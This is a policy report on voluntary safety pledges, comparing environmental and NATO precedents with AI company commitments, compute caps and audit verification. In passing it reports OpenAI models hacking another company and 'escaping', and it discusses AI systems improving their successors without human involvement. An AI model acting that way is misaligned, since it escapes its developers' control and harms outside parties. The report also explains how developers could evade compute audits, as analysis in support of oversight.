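The chemicals case shows that a voluntary system can also serve as a trial for a treaty. In 1989, governments set up a voluntary system that let importing countries refuse certain dangerous chemicals and pesticides. Victor and colleagues describe it as "learning by doing", because officials could test and correct the procedures before governments turned the system into a treaty in 1998.

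Governments choose the form of their promises, which makes the effect of the form hard to judge. The twelve that signed the air pollution declaration were the keenest to cut emissions, while a treaty also had to suit the reluctant countries. The non-binding form let the twelve pledge a larger cut, but this doesn't show that any of them cut more because of it.

A made-up example shows how the comparison can mislead. Suppose there are ten pollution problems, five easy and five hard. Countries will cut pollution by 50 percent in each easy case and 10 percent in each hard one, whatever kind of agreement they sign. If they use declarations for four easy problems and one hard one, and treaties for the rest, the average cut is 42 percent under declarations and 18 percent under treaties. The declarations look more than twice as effective, although legal form made no difference.

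The day before the London conference on the North Sea opened, a British minister told Parliament that there was a strong case for minimising the most dangerous substances, and pointed to proposals he had announced five days earlier. His reply treated phosphorus and nitrogen separately (Hansard, 1987). Britain then accepted the 50 percent aim for toxic substances, where it already had plans, and interpreted the nutrient target narrowly.

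Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Governments may choose non-binding promises because they doubt that they can deliver, which would make such promises look less effective than they are. Nitrogen may be an example. Selection does little to weaken the claim that non-binding form permits bolder promises, because that claim concerns what governments are willing to write down. Testing whether non-binding form also produces better results requires comparing similar governments that face the same problem under different legal forms, and the 1998 cases allow few such comparisons.

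### What the successes had in common

| | NATO, 2014–2021 | NATO, 2022–2026 | Phosphorus | Nitrogen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Slow increase | Nearly all at 2% | Cut by about half | Cut by about a quarter |
| A number and a date | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Common reporting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regular review by ministers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strong reason to act besides the pledge | In a few countries | In most | In most | Weak |
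| Government controls the main source | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |

In both successes, governments had a strong independent reason to act and could deliver the result through their own budgets or a manageable number of facilities. Before 2022, most NATO governments could have raised their defence budgets but saw no urgent need. On nitrogen, environment ministers had neither enough political support nor control over the farms.

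Both the failures and the successes had numbers, deadlines, common reporting and ministerial reviews, so none of these was enough to ensure success. They may still have helped, but the four cases can't show whether they did, because all four had them. The cluster of defence budgets just above 2 percent is the best sign that a number can matter by giving governments already under pressure a definite amount to aim for.

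## Voluntary promises by AI companies and their record

Since 2023, AI companies have made many public promises about safety, some on their own initiative and others at the request of governments. These promises can be judged by four criteria: whether the promise contains a number, whether there is a rule for measuring it, whether the company reports the result, and whether anyone outside the company checks it. NATO's 2 percent pledge meets all four criteria, but none of the AI promises in the table does.

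| Promise | Number | Measurement rule | Public report | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | None | None | On new models only | None |
| OpenAI's compute for alignment, 2023 | 20% | None | None | None |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023–2026 | Few | The company's own tests | Yes | Limited |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A deadline | Each company writes its own | Safety framework | Left to the company |
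| G7 reporting framework, 2025 | None | Common questionnaire | Yes | None |
| White House accord, 2026 | Deadlines, added later | None | None | Auditor hired by the company |
| Anthropic's training delay, 2026 | At least six weeks | None | Essay and prospectus | Possible |
| Anthropic's wait before using new models, 2026 | 14 days | None | None | Possible |

All of these are promises by companies. The United States and China have only begun to discuss agreements between states. Companies have to obey national law, while no authority stands above a government that breaks a non-binding pledge. A regulator may be able to punish a company for misleading the public, and investors can sue over a false statement in a share prospectus. But a company can rewrite its own policy at any time, and its promise doesn't bind its rivals.

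### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, report what the models could and couldn't do, and protect model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. The commitments contained no numeric targets.

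The July version covered only models more powerful than any model then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A company could therefore release a slightly weaker model without testing it and still keep its promise. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They gave a company a point for each indicator if they found enough evidence for it in what the company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, took the top six places.

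The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. Each company was scored on three indicators, so the average amounts to about 8 of 48 possible points, all earned by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its model weights. Some signatories hardly develop models, and others have good reason to keep their security arrangements secret. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about their practices. The scores are therefore better evidence of disclosure than of compliance. The difference matters less than it might seem, because outsiders can't hold a company to a promise without seeing whether the company kept it.

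The study also can't show how much the commitments changed companies' behavior, since it has no scores from before July 2023. Rishi Bommasani, one of its co-authors, had already said in MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024) that it was unclear whether companies would have taken the same measures anyway. The magazine found progress on testing models for flaws and on watermarking AI-generated content. Brandie Nonnecke of UC Berkeley told the magazine that the companies were "essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated".

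The companies had said they would follow the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. When Donald Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked all 16 companies whether they still intended to follow them. According to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, only some explicitly said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but left the commitments in place. No government body had monitored the commitments, so the change of president made little difference to their enforcement.

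Wang and colleagues recommend more precise wording, different commitments for different kinds of company, and a public report six months after each promise. Ideally, the report would separate new measures from those the company already had.

### Seoul and the G7 questionnaire

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish, by the next summit in February 2025, a safety framework describing the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risk below that level.

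The Seoul commitments resemble the Paris Agreement in that each company writes its own limit and a common text specifies roughly what the company's document should contain. But they have no equivalent of the Paris expert reviews, and companies decide how far to involve outsiders. The number of signatories later rose to 20. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI met the February deadline only with a draft and finished its framework in August.

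The G7 governments focused instead on reporting. In 2023 they agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a questionnaire on how companies follow the code. Its seven parts cover topics such as identifying risks, security and governance. Twenty organisations answered in the first round, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic.

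A common questionnaire makes it easier to compare companies than a collection of blog posts would. But most answers are descriptions rather than measurements, and the OECD publishes them without verifying them. A reader can learn that a company tests whether its models can help with biological weapons, but not whether the tests are more thorough than they were a year earlier.

### OpenAI's 20 percent of compute

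In July 2023, OpenAI made a numeric promise when it said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to "superalignment", the problem of keeping AI systems much smarter than people under human control. It announced a new team for the work and gave itself four years to solve the problem.

The promise was based on the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023, so it didn't grow as the company bought more chips. Outsiders didn't know how much compute that was, or whether "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received. OpenAI also didn't explain in the announcement how much the team would get each year.

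In May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI disbanded it, Fortune reported that the team had never received close to 20 percent. Sources who knew the team's work said that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Leike had written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". The sources also said that people inside the company were unsure whether the pledge meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little at first and most of it in the final year. Under the last reading, OpenAI could not have broken its promise after ten months, however little the team had received.

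OpenAI replied that summer. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told US senators that the commitment had always covered the whole company, not one team. Kwon's account is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which described the new team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT.

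The two versions can differ greatly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and then used 50, 100, 200 and 400 units over the next four years.

| Reading of the promise | Compute owed over four years | Share of all compute used |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the compute secured by July 2023 | 20 units | 2.7% |
| 20% of all compute used | 150 units | 20% |

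Altman's wording would require 7.5 times as much compute if it referred to all the compute OpenAI used. But it also let OpenAI count far more activities, perhaps including the routine safety testing that any new product needs. OpenAI never published a figure under either reading, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it kept the promise.

A fairly short measurement rule could have set the number of chip-hours, the start date for counting them, the work that qualifies and the amount due each year. An auditor could then have checked the result against the company's records.

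### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its original safety policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release models beyond certain levels of capability until it had adequate safeguards. In February 2026, the company rewrote the policy and dropped that promise. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that no one would benefit if the company alone stopped training models while rivals raced ahead. The company also argued that no single developer could provide some of the safeguards its old policy required for the most capable models, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. It replaced the fixed promise with regular reports on risk and a public list of safety goals.

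The argument has some force, since less careful rivals may take the place of a company that stops alone. But the pledge was most valuable when keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage. Canada's exit from the Kyoto Protocol was similar. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic had signed. Those commitments don't make restraint depend on having a lead, though they let each company define intolerable risk.

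Chris Painter of METR welcomed the emphasis on reporting, but worried that without a fixed point at which a company must stop, danger could build up gradually without setting off an alarm. The new condition is also weak because Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is significant, much as countries judged at Copenhagen whether others had made comparable efforts.

Companies meant their early safety policies to change. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares such commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases early and improves as it learns. He suggests that critics look at how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve open questions, instead of attacking the policies' lack of rigour. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, later joined the company.

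There is a reasonable case for vague first drafts, since a strict rule based on poor science could do harm. But frequent revision shows progress only if someone can tell whether the new version is stricter or weaker than the old one. AI companies have no equivalent of the Paris rule that each new pledge should go further than the last.

### The September 2026 accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

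Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It sets no penalties and no technical standard for the audits, and it assigns no agency to supervise them. Some signatories were already taking some of the steps it calls for, according to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, so the accord may have changed less than the number of signatures suggests.

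Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* objects in detail to the pact's wording. It was written by someone who used to negotiate security agreements with companies for the US committee that reviews foreign investment. The signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and the article points out that nobody can prove such a statement false. They used "will" only when they promised to meet regularly to develop standards. Negotiators in Paris fought over the same distinction when they debated "shall" and "should."

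The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more positive. It argues that a voluntary system can adapt as the technology changes, and that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, might punish companies that break their public promises. It also asks who would decide whether a company's controls are "robust", as the accord requires. The commission would have a much easier case against a company that had promised an audit by a set date and never hired an auditor.

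The companies agreed some dates on 3 December, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Reuters lists them from a White House statement:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls on how models behave |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
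| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance |

The dates are a clear improvement, because a journalist can now ask each company on 1 January whether it has an auditor. But the deadlines are for procedures, and a company could meet all of them without making any model safer. The deadline for having an auditor is also a month before the deadline for standards, so a company can choose its auditor before deciding what the auditor will check.

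Each company writes its own standards, and the audit results go to a committee of its board. Reviewers under the Paris Agreement at least apply common reporting rules and publish their findings. Companies could move closer to that model by publishing their standards and a summary of each audit.

Another chance to set common standards may come with a report from an interagency group called the Super Intelligence Force. The group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Counting from Trump's announcement of it on 4 October, the report would be due at the start of February 2027.

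### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks. Mynavi News reports that the start moved from November to January 2027, while small-scale research continued.

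Amodei wanted the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as people intend. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and related work, and more than 100 others were to follow. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

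Anthropic filed a prospectus in October, before selling shares to the public. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company disclosed it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to guard against theft of the weights. Anthropic listed the delay among its business risks and warned that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

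The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. If training was going to slip to December anyway, part of the six-week delay would have happened without any pledge. Climate targets measured against a business-as-usual projection have the same weakness. Anthropic also decides when its own security is good enough.

The prospectus makes it more likely that the delay is real, since a false statement there could bring legal trouble, as Tech Trenches concedes. But it supports only the claim that Anthropic had put off training. It doesn't establish an original date, and investors are unlikely to sue a company for resuming training early.

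Opinions differ on how much the company gave up. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, a longer delay that received less publicity, and that it released updated models on 9 November. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day the essay came out, but they were about to enter a major set of stock indices, which forces some funds to buy. The rise is therefore poor evidence of what investors thought a delay would cost.

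The delay also shows that a company can still pause after dropping its pledge to do so. OpenAI, too, suspended some training in 2026 after its models had hacked another company. These pauses were probably more useful than many formal promises, but rivals can't plan around a pause that a company hasn't promised in advance.

### The waiting period

Amodei's essay also announced a trial waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Research on safety and security can go ahead. Amodei wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human involvement, and to give researchers time to study each new model before it helps build the next.

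He also proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend, for frontier models significantly more capable than earlier ones. His four other principles for legislation were mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, and a power for authorities to block models whose safeguards don't match their capabilities.

A simple calculation by this report's author shows how much such a rule would slow a company down. Suppose researchers work *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one. During a wait of *d* days, they use the old model to do work that would have taken *d*/*s* days with the new one, so the wait delays them by *d*(1 − 1/*s*) days.

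| Speed with the new model, relative to the old | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.3 days lost | 5.5 days lost | 8.2 days lost |
| 1.5 times | 4.7 days lost | 20 days lost | 30 days lost |
| 3 times | 9.3 days lost | 40 days lost | 60 days lost |

The rule delays development only slightly while new models help little with research, and the delay grows as AI takes over the research. This is sensible for a limit on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's 14 days therefore probably delay its next model by less than a week for now, unless each new model speeds up research a great deal.

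The best evidence on that speed-up comes from METR, which studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to Tech Trenches, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed around 80 percent of the acceleration to the company's use of AI. The estimate covers a year and several models, so the gain from any single model is probably smaller.

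A workable rule would also need to define exactly when the wait begins and what counts as safety work. Developers save intermediate versions of a model during training, so if the wait began only when training ended, they could use a nearly finished version before then. Safety work also overlaps with capability work. For example, a tool that finds errors in training code could make a model both safer and more capable.

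A legally required wait would also apply to Anthropic's domestic rivals, so no American developer would fall behind another by obeying it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but slow down only if the whole industry did, and that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. The delay and the 14-day trial go slightly further than that position on slowing down, but a company with those incentives is unlikely to adopt a 90-day wait alone.

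The legislation is still a proposal. Tech Trenches notes that the essay names no bill or sponsor for the waiting period, and that a draft bill Anthropic had promoted in Congress weeks earlier was much weaker. Under that draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. On the same day as the essay, OpenAI called for limits on how capable AI may become but didn't suggest a number either.

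### What embedded evaluators could check

An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who works inside a company with access similar to an employee's, in order to judge its safety practices independently. Anthropic committed itself to accepting such evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI followed. They could check much of what outsiders can't see:

| Claim | Records an evaluator could inspect | What would remain uncertain |
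|---|---|---|
| Pretraining started at least six weeks late | Dated plans, staff messages and logs of large training runs | Whether the original date was realistic |
| Capability researchers didn't use a new model for 14 days | Logs of who used the model and for what | Whether some "safety" work also raised capabilities |
| Security is good enough to resume training | Results of attempted break-ins, lists of people with access | How much security is enough |

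The logs are the strongest evidence here, because a large training run uses thousands of chips and would be hard to hide from someone with access to the company's computing systems. An evaluator with that access could also verify proposed reports on how a company divides its compute.

The companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised. Mowshowitz praises them for letting evaluators in, but writes that they have not granted full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. In METR's study, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public has to trust METR's judgement on the central question. This is still better than trusting Anthropic's, because METR has less to gain from a flattering answer.

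An evaluator is less independent if the company chooses it, pays it or can end its access. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed regulation under which developers would use evaluators with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder. A rating and assignment system would stop developers from picking the most lenient evaluator. No comparable safeguards apply to the auditors that companies are due to hire under the White House accord.

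Anthropic could make its next delay much easier to verify, with few drawbacks. It could give an evaluator the planned start date before deciding on any delay, and let the evaluator publish the planned and actual dates afterwards. For the 14-day wait, the evaluator could publish the date training ended, the date capability researchers first used the model and the number of exceptions. These figures would not reveal how the model works, though competitors would learn something about the company's schedule.

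## Pledges to limit computing power for AI

A developer that wants to limit its AI work in a way outsiders can check could pledge to limit its compute. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says compute suits this purpose because people can measure it and only a few companies have much of it. According to the brief, outsiders could verify the amount of compute and how it is allocated, either now or in the near future.

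Such a pledge could limit any of four quantities. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Quantity | Example | What it restrains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per training run | No run above 10^26 FLOP | The largest single models | Better algorithms, repeated smaller runs, compute used after training |
| Chips owned | At most 1 million chips | Everything a company does with its own chips | Rented chips, faster chips, what the chips are used for |
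| Total AI R&D compute | At most 200 million chip-hours a quarter | Training and experiments together | Ideas that need little compute, research labelled as something else |
| Share of compute spent on AI R&D | At most 10% | The balance between research and other uses | Growth in total compute |

### Estimating the size of a training run

To estimate the operations in a training run, multiply the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the length of the run in seconds, and utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Suppose 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, run for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at 40 percent utilisation:

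100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

Chips never reach full utilisation because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. An outsider may be able to count the chips but usually has to guess their utilisation. The same run comes to 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP at 30 percent utilisation and 3.9 × 10^26 at 50 percent.

The developer can check the figure against the model's size and training data. Training a standard language model takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 52 trillion tokens would also need about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

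The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, which brings extra duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting. Under the European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, developers may estimate the total either way, but the estimate should be accurate to within 30 percent in their best judgement. For the run above, that allows a true figure between 2.2 and 4.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The margin hardly matters for a run 31 times over the threshold, but a developer near the threshold could report 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP and satisfy the accuracy rule even if the true figure were 1.04 × 10^25.

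The EU counts compute cumulatively, including what is used for pretraining, generating artificial training data and fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model), so a developer can't stay under the threshold by dividing one model's training into stages. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

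Rules like these matter because vague ones leave loopholes. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), Casper, Bailey and Schreier recommend counting all the compute a project uses. They wrote before the Commission's guidelines appeared, when the only public guidance they knew of came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

Even under precise rules, developers report their own compute figures. Ansari (2026) finds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom has set up an independent technical check on these figures.

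### What a limit on training runs misses

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose they halve the compute needed every year, and a pledge limits each training run to 10^26 FLOP. After three years, a run within the limit could produce a model that would have taken 8 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. To keep capabilities level, the limit would have to fall to 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP by then.

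The lower the limit, the harder it is to police, because a company can break it with fewer chips. At the speed and utilisation above, each chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days.

| Limit per run | Chips needed to reach it in 90 days | How the site looks from above |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | About 320,000 | Conspicuous |
| 10^26 FLOP | About 32,000 | Unusually large cooling equipment |
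| 10^25 FLOP | About 3,200 | Hard to tell from other commercial buildings |
| 10^24 FLOP | About 320 | Nothing distinctive |

The descriptions draw on *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which reports that satellites can reliably find sites with about 10,000 or more H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip roughly as fast as the one in the example. The evidence for that cutoff is thin. It comes from a single analysis, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The strict limits in proposed international agreements range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, so some of them would depend on finding sites that satellites probably can't identify. A developer could also use fewer chips for longer, since reaching 10^26 FLOP in a year takes only about 8,000.

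Developers can also get around a threshold by using compute outside the main training run. Ansari lists four ways to do this, which Pistillo and Villalobos identified. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, transfer a larger model's abilities to a smaller one (distillation), or enlarge a model after its initial training. It can also let the finished model use more compute on each question, which can improve the answers without more training. The EU's cumulative count covers much of the first three, but not the compute a model uses while answering customers. One of the proposed agreements adds a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for training after the main run.

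### Counting chips

A limit on chips avoids these disputes because it restricts every use at once. That is also its main drawback, since a company with fewer chips has to serve fewer customers as well as train smaller models.

Chips are fairly easy to trace to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Researchers know much less about where the chips are. Epoch's public catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15 percent of them, though it did not try to include smaller sites. New chips are easier to trace than old ones because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors.

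However, chip ownership is a poor guide to who uses the chips, because companies can rent them. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 remote access to data centres, much of it abroad, supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of its compute suitable for training the most advanced models. These estimates come from ChinaTalk's own model and are uncertain. In April, ChinaTalk put the overall share at more than a third.

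A count of chips also treats slow and fast ones alike. A company that replaced a million chips with a million twice as fast would double its computing power without owning more chips. A better pledge would limit the combined speed of all the chips a company owns or rents.

### An amount or a share

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, would rather limit AI R&D compute, which covers experiments as well as training runs. In the November 2026 post *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, co-author Eli Lifland argues that delaying only the large runs would let companies keep improving their algorithms and build up a "software overhang". This stock of unused improvements could cause a sudden jump when large runs resumed, or China could steal it. Limiting R&D compute would also slow the search for better algorithms, though researchers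 could still have good ideas that need few experiments.

A pledge could limit R&D compute to a fixed amount or to a share of the company's total. A share has the same weakness as some countries' emissions intensity targets. Anthropic's accounts, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, provide an example. The last two rows of the table are the outlet's estimates.

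| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (52%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |
| Serving paying customers, at most | 44% | 27% |

If Anthropic had pledged to keep its R&D share at 52 percent, it could have spent about $4.6 billion on R&D in 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. Even a 10 percent cap would have allowed nearly fourfold growth, though from a smaller base, from $0.23 billion to $0.90 billion. These categories don't exactly match the proposed ones, because "internal use" can include work other than AI research.

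Even a strict limit on the share of compute used for R&D can allow large increases in R&D compute over several years, because total compute grows. The world's AI chip capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Bug's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*. Suppose a developer with a million chips grows at that rate and always uses 10 percent of its compute for R&D. After two years, its R&D compute has grown 11-fold, from the equivalent of 100,000 chips to 1.09 million, more than its entire fleet at the start.

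A fixed amount prevents this, but someone has to decide how much each company gets. A single limit would barely affect a small developer, while separate limits would have to be negotiated. Using the same percentage for every company is simpler, and it leaves the largest company with the largest research budget, which may make that company more willing to agree. A sensible compromise would combine a percentage with a ceiling on annual growth in R&D compute.

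### Minimums for customers and safety research

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to "pace", or deliberately slow, automated AI development. Soon afterwards, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed several ways for the government to do this. Under one, developers would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute for external inference, meaning running models for customers, and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable.

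Minimums have the same effect as a cap on R&D, but they also specify where the freed compute should go. A developer would still get some value from that compute. Anthropic, for example, reports that customers want more computing power than it has, so it could sell at least some of what it stopped using for research. The change would still be drastic, since Anthropic used at most about 34 percent of its compute to serve paying and free users combined in the first half of 2026.

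The proposal relies on auditors with extensive access inside each company to check that work labelled as external inference really served customers. A developer could get around this check by paying another firm to generate training data with the developer's own model and then buying the data back. The proposal would therefore have developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data.

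Safety research is even harder to classify, because much of it makes a model both safer and more capable. The proposal would therefore make companies publish the code and results by default. A company that did capability research in this category would pay for all of it but share the benefits with competitors, so it would have little reason to try. However, researchers may avoid using the company's best models and methods if they would have to publish the details, which could make the safety research less relevant. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing exceptions for sensitive code, starting with a minimum of about 5 percent and raising it once the rules work.

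The project also admits that a constant percentage slows progress at the wrong time. Most of the delay would come while AI systems are relatively weak, but the project expects the greatest danger later, when AI does much of the research itself. It would prefer limits on estimated risk if someone could measure risk well. But a compute percentage leaves less to an assessor's judgement, so a hostile government would find it harder to use against a particular company it disliked.

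### Verified compute allocation disclosures

Lifland's November post starts with a more modest step, which he calls verified compute allocation disclosures. Companies would regularly report how they divide their compute among uses such as AI R&D, safety research and external inference, and third-party auditors would verify the reports, ideally with government support. Lifland would like companies to publish the figures, but considers this less essential than the audit. Companies would not have to limit anything at first, but they could prove a claim such as "we use 10 percent of our compute for AI R&D" and later turn it into a pledge.

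Lifland argues that nearly every plan to slow AI development needs such a system, even if the plan never mentions compute. The easiest way to cheat is to do the forbidden work on chips that nobody is monitoring. An auditor therefore has to establish that the visible chips are doing what the company claims and that there are no hidden ones. For example, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using a new model in capability research. An evaluator who reads the logs of one group of computers can't confirm that Anthropic kept this promise if the company might be running the model on others.

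Lifland is probably right about limits on research, but the lack of a disclosure system is no reason to delay simpler promises. An evaluator can verify when a very large training run starts, such as the one Anthropic postponed, without classifying every other use of the company's chips. Lifland rates his confidence in the overall argument as medium.

Common categories would also prevent companies from choosing figures that sound informative but reveal little. In July 2026, Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reported that OpenAI had increased a hundredfold in six months the share of its compute used to write internal AI code. Without a starting value, readers can't tell whether the share rose from 0.01 to 1 percent or from 0.5 to 50 percent.

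### How hidden chips affect a cap

Suppose a developer declares 1,000,000 chips and uses 100,000 of them for AI R&D, exactly 10 percent. It also has 50,000 undeclared chips and uses all of them for R&D. Its true share is then 150,000 out of 1,050,000, or 14.3 percent.

The hidden chips make up less than 5 percent of the fleet, but they increase R&D compute by half. Under a 50 percent cap, the same chips would increase it by only a tenth. In general, if the hidden chips equal a share *h* of the declared fleet and the cap is *c*, they raise R&D compute by a fraction *h*/*c*. A stricter cap therefore needs more accurate verification, much as a low limit on training runs does.

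Poor records can hide just as much. A million chips provide 2.16 billion chip-hours in 90 days. If an auditor can account for only 95 percent of them, the missing 108 million chip-hours equal 50,000 chips running for the full 90 days. At 40 percent utilisation, those chips could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, enough for a training run more than 15 times the EU threshold.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if the owner is determined to hide them. This is more worrying for an agreement between governments than for an American company's pledge, because a company would have to hide the site from its suppliers, power company and staff, all of whom are subject to American courts. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to verify a domestic rule if the penalties for cheating were harsh.

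### A limit that applies only when risks rise

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, is more cautious about slowing down. Its response to the July letter proposes that the government first specify which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. The government would encourage only companies that crossed a threshold to move compute and staff to other work, such as serving customers, building applications, making models safer, or helping society withstand attacks that use AI.

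The Institute favours this because the benefits of faster AI could be large and the evidence on the risks is still uncertain. Companies would give up nothing if the dangerous form of automation never arrived. The Institute's plan would allocate compute in much the same way as the AI Futures Project's minimums, so the two mainly disagree about when to start.

The conditional version depends heavily on its thresholds, but IFP doesn't propose any numbers and leaves them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body within the US Commerce Department. Until someone sets the thresholds, a company can endorse the idea without knowing what it would have to do. Thresholds could also apply to one company but not its rivals, which would give companies a reason to avoid measuring their models carefully.

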